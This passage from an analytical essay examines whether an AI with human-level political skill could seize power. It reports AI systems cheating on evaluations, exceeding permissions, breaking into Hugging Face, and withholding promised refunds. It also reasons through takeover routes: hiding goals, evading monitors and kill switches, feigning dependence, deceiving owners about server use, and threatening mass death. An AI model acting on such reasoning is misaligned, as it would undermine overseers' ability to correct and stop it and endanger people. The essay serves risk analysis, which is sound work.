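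That estimate is very rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so difficulty doesn't rise with task length as smoothly as METR's curve assumes. The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the assumptions about human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

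The original tests also no longer measure the newest models well. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests.

In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure. Models still do worse when a task calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The latest models did come much closer to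 an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier. Weak judgment matters for a takeover because nobody can automatically check whether a political plan is good.

AI is also less reliable at ordinary work than at METR's original tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

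Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these results with the benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times what OpenAI's own data show. That puts the horizon for real work at OpenAI at about 12 minutes. The comparison may be unfair to AI, because some of the tasks that staff handed over may have been impossible. But the research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models some of its own work. None of them met its standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI ability, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

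These agents can finish many tasks that take hours, but they still fail at some that take minutes. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task in a ten-task plan would complete all ten only 11% of the time, unless it could repair its failures.

Business simulations test whether an AI can do that over a longer period. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine for months. Some runs collapsed after one misunderstanding. In one run, the model decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. A harder version lasts a simulated year and starts with $500. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing with about $8,000 on average, partly by promising customers refunds it didn't pay. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Later models may well do better, but the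 simulation is forgiving because a bad month costs only money.

### Many attempts by many systems

Even if each AI gets only one try, people may have to stop many AIs. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of success, as in the earlier example with four steps. If ten systems try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, and with a hundred systems it is about 95%.

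The commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* imagined a would-be world ruler facing a thousand small obstacles, and added that a thousand ambitious AIs might produce one winner. At the odds worked out earlier for those obstacles, the chance that at least one of the thousand AIs would succeed is only about 4%.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because people learn from failures. If the first attempt had a 3% chance of success and each failure halved the next attempt's chance, the chance that any attempt succeeded would stay below 6%, however many systems tried. For example, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra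 never did. This is encouraging, although a model could learn to behave well only in tests like this.

But later AI systems can learn from failures too. They may read reports of what went wrong and how people noticed, and they will probably be more capable anyway. If the chance of success rose by three percentage points with each attempt, from 3% on the first to 30% on the tenth, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 84%.

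Repeating an attempt also helps less if every system has the same weakness. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore let it complete at most about two-thirds of these tasks. Likewise, if ten copies all misunderstood how a government would react, they would be little more likely to succeed than one.

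*On first critical tries in AI alignment* considers AIs that seek power at about the same time without having agreed to. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one AI's open attempt could prompt others to act, either to get a share of the winnings or because they expect a crackdown if the first attempt fails. In the decision rule, an expected crackdown lowers *C*, so attempts that previously weren't worth making become worthwhile. People would have no time to learn from one failure before the next attempt, whereas if the attempts were six months apart, people might regain full control between them.

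The AIs that act first would be the most overconfident, so they might be far from ready. Suppose a hundred hidden AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare. The right answer is ten, and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of two years. The most optimistic AI would typically act after about five years, when it was only half ready. Its failure might persuade people that AI was too clumsy to be dangerous, which would help the 99 still waiting.

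## What handicaps would a human-level AI have that human power-seekers do not?

An AI as skilled as the best human politicians could still lack most of what helped them win power. Joseph Stalin, for example, had been a Bolshevik for nearly 20 years when he became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922. The job let him fill posts throughout the party, and the people he promoted helped him defeat his rivals.

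| Asset | How Stalin used it | Position of an AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | He could join a party, vote and hold posts | It can't own property or sign a contract in its own name |
| Office | He gave party jobs to his supporters | It has whatever access people give it, and they can take it back |
| A body | He met provincial officials in person | It needs people or robots for physical work |
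| Personal trust | Lenin had known him for years and backed him | Users rely on it, but few would take risks for it |
| Armed followers | The secret police arrested his opponents | It has none of its own |
| Legitimacy | He presented himself as Lenin's heir | Hardly anyone thinks an AI has a right to rule |

Millions of people trust chatbots enough to ask about their health or their marriage, but that trust is shallow. They trust the chatbot as a product, so if they caught one copy plotting, they would probably stop trusting all the others.

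An AI also can't bargain openly. Stalin allied himself with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, then turned on them both. All four men expected the others to want power, so proposing an alliance revealed nothing new. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that if an AI offered to share power with humans, it would show that it had considered taking power for itself, which would give them a strong reason to switch it off.

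### Money and legal identity

American lawmakers are trying to keep AI from having legal standing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered laws denying that AI can be conscious or a legal person. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2. A similar bill in Missouri would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, according to a Missouri House summary.

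These laws would hardly matter if nobody knew that an AI was involved. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions of dollars without having to prove they were human. But Satoshi appears never to have spent most of this fortune, and spending it would attract attention because every Bitcoin payment is public and many people watch those coins. The example therefore shows that someone can get rich anonymously, but not that they can use the money to build anything.

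North Korea has had more success earning money under false identities. Its IT workers posed as Americans to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. An AI could do the same kind of work. But the companies sent out laptops that had to be in the United States, so the workers needed an American, Christina Chapman, to keep the machines running in her house. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

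Companies are also giving AI agents legitimate ways to pay for things. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mastercard's system for agents was live for US cardholders and that Visa's was in trials. Payments from one piece of software to another were still tiny. Visa puts the total for x402, an open system for such payments, at about $15 million over 109.6 million transactions since May 2025, or 14 cents each. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) describes companies competing to build for a market that has not yet developed.

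An agent that pays this way is spending someone else's money, and that person or company will see the bill. However, *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, says US law doesn't clearly settle who is responsible if an agent makes a wrong or fraudulent payment. Until it does, each party may assume that another is checking the payments.

### Authority that people hand over

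An AI may be appointed to office without having to win it. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, saying it would keep corruption out of government contracts. But Diella has no party or voters behind it, and Rama's government can switch it off.

Karnofsky expects businesses and armed forces to hand AI much more than this. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he predicts that companies will involve AI in high-level decisions because it's profitable, and that AI may end up operating large numbers of robots, drones and military aircraft. An AI in that position would have something like armed followers without recruiting anyone.

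Military use of AI has grown, but people have kept most of the authority. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred meters if jamming cuts off the pilot, usually after a person has picked the target. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though people can disagree about what is appropriate. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

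### The hardware a model needs

Any AI also depends on computers that somebody else owns. How much hardware it needs depends mostly on its size. A model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), each stored in *b* bits, takes up *N* × *b*/8 bytes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or about 0.67 terabytes. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes running it on one server with two consumer graphics cards and 1.15 terabytes of memory, and a small office could house such a server.

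The leading American companies don't publish the size of their best models. If one had ten trillion parameters at 4 bits each, it would take up 5 terabytes and wouldn't fit on that server. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI run models on its NVL72 racks, which each connect 72 AI chips. The first version of this rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold such a model, and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes.

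An AI that escaped from its owner could probably run on a rack or two rented by a front company, but it would have far less computing power than its opponents. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. One rack draws about 1/130,000 of that. To reach even 0.1% of that capacity, the AI would need about 130 racks and 16 megawatts of electricity, which is much harder to hide.

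The largest sites hold a good deal of the total:

| Data center | Capacity (megawatts) | Computing power (equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

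These five, all in the United States, account for about 28% of the capacity of the 99 sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and that it misses many smaller sites. Ownership is even more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

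This concentration makes it easier for people to find and switch off most of the hardware an AI could use. But an AI that one of these companies trusted could have access to a large share of the world's computing power without stealing any of it.

### Supply chains

Chips and the equipment that powers them wear out. AI Impacts puts the working life of an AI chip at about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making a replacement, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in their engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone would also soon lose its electricity unless it had machines to run the grid.

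In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could sustain itself without human labor. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

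Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the robots have far worse hands than people do and break down too often to be worth the money. He also expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest. Someone would still have to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile, to do the last 1%, so the total number of people needed would remain large.

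Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI to do this work because chips are scarce and automating their production would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at working things out by trial and error.

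An AI that took over but left people alive wouldn't need to be self-sufficient, just as Stalin relied on other people's labor. Lee can imagine an AI running a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it. To force them to obey, the AI would need police, soldiers, or robots that could do the same job. Dependence on human labor is therefore a strong reason for an AI not to kill everyone soon, but a weaker obstacle to ruling people.

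Supplies would be a problem in any fight over territory. In February 2022, a Russian column about 60 kilometers long stalled on its way to Kyiv, partly because it ran short of fuel and food. An AI might plan deliveries better than the Russian army did, but it would need trucks, drivers and fuel depots, all of which its enemies could see and attack. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which robots build more robots until they rival the world economy, perhaps in about a year. It says that chip factories are the main difficulty and that a buildup this large could be hard to hide.

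### Switched off, altered or replaced

In January 1923, Lenin dictated a note urging the party to remove Stalin as General Secretary, but he was too ill to do it himself. Senior party members heard the note in May 1924, after his death. Stalin's allies defended him and he kept his job. A company that distrusts an AI can delete the model's files without having to win a vote, and *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes that this is far easier than killing a person. The company can also retrain the model to pursue different goals, search it for hidden ones, or replace it just because a newer model is cheaper.

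Switching off an AI that resists is harder. Powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

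Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring were less reassuring. Across ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside the leading companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small unauthorized operation, but couldn't have kept it going if the company had made a serious effort to stop it. METR expected harder-to-stop operations to become much more plausible within months, so this finding may already be out of date.

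An AI's owner can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computers. Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" deals with part of this problem by blocking the passwords and permissions an agent uses. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should need a valid license to run. Existing chips don't have a licensing mechanism strong enough to resist a determined attacker, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate for licensing to work.

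If a hostile AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options for stopping it would be drastic. Vermeer, writing for the research organization RAND, examines three that the United States might try by itself: shutting down the global internet, releasing specialized AI to fight the hostile one, and using electromagnetic pulses from high above the Earth. A pulse covering a large area would require detonating a nuclear weapon, and it could destroy electronics that people need to survive.

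People might also hesitate to switch off an AI they relied on. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people could keep the legal power to do so long after using it had become impractical. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Suddenly losing an AI that ran hospitals, warehouses and power stations could be far worse. An AI could lead people to depend on it just by being useful. Karnofsky adds that it might deceive its owner into thinking the servers it ran on were doing company work while it used them for its own plans.

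### Handicaps that depend on deployment

Whether an AI lacks money, authority and weapons depends almost entirely on how people deploy it. Governments could keep it away from weapons, and companies could require a person to approve every large payment. These restrictions are technically feasible, though they have drawbacks and rivals who did without them might get ahead. How easily people can shut an AI down also depends on deployment, since they can keep a manual way of doing essential work and avoid letting AI manage the systems that control it.

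A human-level AI would lack a body and a chip factory, and better social skill wouldn't give it either one. Those handicaps will last until robots improve, whatever rules people adopt. Human-level social skill also wouldn't be enough to make people accept an AI as their rightful ruler. The AI could work through a human leader instead, but it would then depend on that leader until it had other ways to control his forces.

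Some legal scholars want to remove one handicap, AI systems' inability to own property and make contracts. They argue that AI systems with these rights would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that these scholars exclude the most capable AI from this argument, which might not need anything from humans.

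Mohseni's model shows how trade could fail. Suppose that an AI cares nothing for people, and that without them it could produce a fraction θ of what it could produce with their help. If it gives people a share *x* of all resources, it keeps 1 − *x*, so cooperating pays only if

1 − *x* > θ

Suppose also that AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If a quarter is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going, a deal that benefits both sides is possible only while θ is below 75%. People could therefore end up worse off well before AI was fully self-sufficient. But the model treats all AI systems as a single party, and people might get better terms if several competed for human workers.

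If θ reached 100%, people would have to rely on threats. In this example, they could get their quarter only if they could do damage worth more than a quarter of everything the AI could produce. Being able to reliably switch off most of its hardware might be enough, but being able to shut down one company's servers probably wouldn't.

Mohseni also draws on research about why wars start. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so the other side may prefer to act while it still can. An AI with human-level political skill would probably understand this and have good reason to seem more dependent on people than it was.

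## What could make up for merely human strategy and social skill?

An AI that can't outthink its opponents might still outnumber them. Karnofsky thinks human-level AI could defeat humanity mainly because there would be so many copies of it. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same hardware to run a huge number of copies.

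In 2022 he assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that went into training could then keep a single copy running for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years, which is the same as running 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

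Karnofsky adapted these figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparing it with the human brain. He assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036 and would take a tenth as much computing power to run as Cotra's central estimate. Without that reduction, the hardware could run only 30 million copies. He also assumed that a trained system can work without further training. One reader suggested that a system that had to keep improving itself might constantly need a large fraction of its training hardware, so far fewer copies could run.

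Hardware for that many agents may exist well before 2036. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, if all the agents used the most capable current models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that these agents, running around the clock, would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model.

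These totals resemble Karnofsky's but measure something different. His 300 million copies ran on one developer's hardware, and each could do anything a person can do from a computer. Epoch's agents would work for many rival companies and their customers, and current agents still fail at a lot of office work. But comparisons with the brain may give numbers that are too low. In 2025, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's computing power by the brain's and got about 100,000 digital workers, roughly 500 times fewer than its own method gave. The capacity to run agents is also growing quickly, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* contrasts that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in computing power.

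### What numbers don't supply

Many copies of a planner may plan no better than one if they all make the same mistakes. If each copy answers 60% of strategic questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 copies will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all get the same 40% of questions wrong, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, however many copies vote.

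The human-level limit applies to a single system, so a million copies that divide up the work well might plan better than any human organization. How much the extra copies help depends on the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, whereas a second research team may only repeat what the first one did. Some work also has to happen in order, and extra workers can't shorten the wait. For example, a plan to gain influence through a junior minister depends on his being promoted, and adding copies won't speed that up proportionally.

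Karnofsky's calculation also doesn't explain why the copies would all want the same thing. He asks readers to suppose that AIs cooperate against humanity and notes that they could simply email each other. Commenters objected that AIs built for different purposes might differ as much as people do, and that even a small difference in goals might divide very powerful systems. One reply was that AIs developed in very similar ways might resemble each other more than they resemble people.

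A large population of copies would also find it harder to keep a secret, since any one of them might slip up in front of a monitor. And it would have no physical force of its own, so a hundred million agents couldn't stop one technician from cutting the power to a data center unless they controlled locks, robots or armed people. Karnofsky thinks AIs might get robots by helping people manufacture them and building in hidden ways to take control.

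Keeping the number of AIs small would still leave some danger, because a lot of computing power would be available for other uses. The researcher Carl Shulman compares this to dry tinder. A single escaped AI could multiply quickly if it managed to rent or steal enough of the hardware.

### Superhuman technology, ordinary politics

An AI with ordinary political skill might make up for it by being far better than people at hacking, mathematics or biology. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods, and moved up their own switch to the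 new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

An AI that found a weakness like this and told nobody might learn its opponents' plans without recruiting spies. But knowing an enemy's plans isn't enough to defeat them. In May 1941, British codebreakers gave the Allied commander on Crete much of the German plan for invading the island, and the Germans still captured it in less than two weeks.

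Others might also soon find the weakness the AI was keeping secret. Two companies made their discoveries within months of each other, though they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. Axelrod's reasoning about when to use a surprise implies that an AI that expected others to find the weakness soon should use it early, even if little was at stake.

In ordinary cyberattacks, AI has so far given attackers more speed than new abilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The best models are well ahead of what these attackers use. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that two of them solved the hardest hacking test that AISI has built, which contained no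 deliberately planted flaw. Such skill is also becoming cheap. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which a model that anyone can download hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

AI also helps defenders. The head of the NCSC said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An AI would have a large advantage only if it were well ahead of the systems defenders used, or if people were slow to install the fixes.

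Superhuman hacking would help most with gathering resources, because an AI could steal money and computing power without persuading anyone. It could make concealment easier if the AI altered the records its monitors relied on. It could also remove steps that depended on recruits, which would shorten the plan. It would help much less with ruling. An AI might be able to shut down a country's power grid, but to collect taxes and enforce laws it would need people who cooperated or machines to replace them, as would a human leader using AI to seize power.

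Technical skill hasn't usually given people political power by itself. The physicists of the Manhattan Project could build an atomic bomb when nobody else could, but they didn't decide how to use it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before he used the bomb. Truman never saw it. But the physicists weren't trying to take over, and the army controlled the bombs, whereas an AI might discover something it could use without anyone's help.

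An AI with human-level political skill might also improve. Bostrom noted that an AI that was good enough at AI research could develop the skills it lacked. But if it did this by building a successor, it would face the same problem its makers had of getting a cleverer system to share its goals.

### Destruction without rule

Killing many people takes less political skill than governing them. A government needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers to obey it for years, whereas a mass murderer may need no helpers and doesn't need his victims' cooperation. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He needed only the trust that came with his job and a few minutes alone. An AI that was superhuman at biology, or that people had trusted with weapons, might do far more damage with no better social skills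 than his.

Killing everyone is much harder. Sienicki and Sienicki think extinction needs a separate argument, because people live all over the world in different circumstances and some could adapt after a disaster. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive. Institutions can also survive enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a third and half of England's population in 1348 and 1349, and in 1351 Parliament passed laws to hold down the survivors' wages.

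An AI that still needed human labor would have a reason not to kill people, unless its goal didn't require it to survive or it wrongly believed that its robots could replace that labor. An AI with only human-level judgment could easily make that mistake. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might also get an obedient AI to help it kill people.

The AI could instead threaten mass death to make people leave it alone. North Korea is poor and has few allies, but its nuclear weapons make other countries reluctant to attack it. However, blackmail takes political skill, because the AI would have to reveal itself and convince people that it would carry out the threat even if it couldn't survive without them. Governments might try to find it and shut it down instead of giving in.

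### Losing control without a plot

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have stayed reasonably good for people because they needed people to take part. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments have a reason to use it instead, and those that refuse lose out to their competitors. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

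Citizens might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profited from replacing them could spend those profits influencing politicians and public opinion. Making each AI do what its developers intend wouldn't solve this, because people would still have reasons to replace each other with AI. Kulveit and his coauthors think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think it could even end in human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well and might no longer be able to secure them.

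The greater AI's advantage over people, the less time people would have to respond. Suppose companies run by AI start with 1% of the economy, and those run by people grow 5% a year. If the AI-run companies grow 10% a year, they take about 99 years to reach half the economy. If they grow 35% a year, they take about 18 years. Voters could change course many times in a century, but 18 years might not be enough if hospitals, armies and courts came to depend on AI in the meantime.

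Oil states are a partial test of the argument about taxes. Qatar's government gets most of its money from oil and gas, doesn't tax its citizens' salaries, and gives them little say in how it rules. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was already a democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has another source of money, though Norway still needs its citizens to work.

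One critic of Kulveit's argument thinks losing relative power needn't make people worse off. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many still lived well. People could likewise live off their property, as retirees do, and the law could protect them as it protects any individual from the rest of society. The critic adds that AIs may deserve moral consideration themselves, so a world where they flourished might be a good one.

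Others replied that AIs might earn more from their property than people did and eventually own nearly everything. Suppose people and AIs each start with half of all wealth, and people's wealth grows 5% a year while the AIs' grows 10%. After 50 years, people are 11 times as rich but own only 9% of the total. They can live very well on that if the AIs respect their property rights. One reader doubted that the law would bind a superintelligence, since chimpanzees couldn't have made a law to keep humans out of their habitat. This comparison is weaker for AIs that are no better at politics than people, especially if those AIs rely on the same laws to protect their property from each other.

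Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people if they can still take the decisions back, replace the systems and reform their institutions.

### What each route still needs

Limiting an AI to human-level strategy and social skill weakens four steps of the takeover argument. Some of these routes avoid more of them than others:

| Route | Hiding its goals | Making a long plan work the first time | Defeating opponents | Gaining a decisive advantage |
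|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Needed, and harder with more copies | Needed, though copies can check each other's work | Needed, but it might outproduce them | Needed |
| Technical superiority | Needed until it acts | Needed, but the plan can be shorter | Needed, against people with similar AI | Needed, but a large enough technical lead would provide it |
| Destruction without rule | Needed until the attack | Needed, but with fewer steps | Needed only until the damage is done | Not needed, except perhaps to kill everyone |
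| Gradual loss of control | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but the handover must become irreversible |

An AI that wanted to take over could also combine these routes by waiting while people gave it more and more work for their own reasons. It might eventually have the numbers, equipment and authority that a plotter normally has to acquire in secret. Until then, it would only have to hide its intentions.
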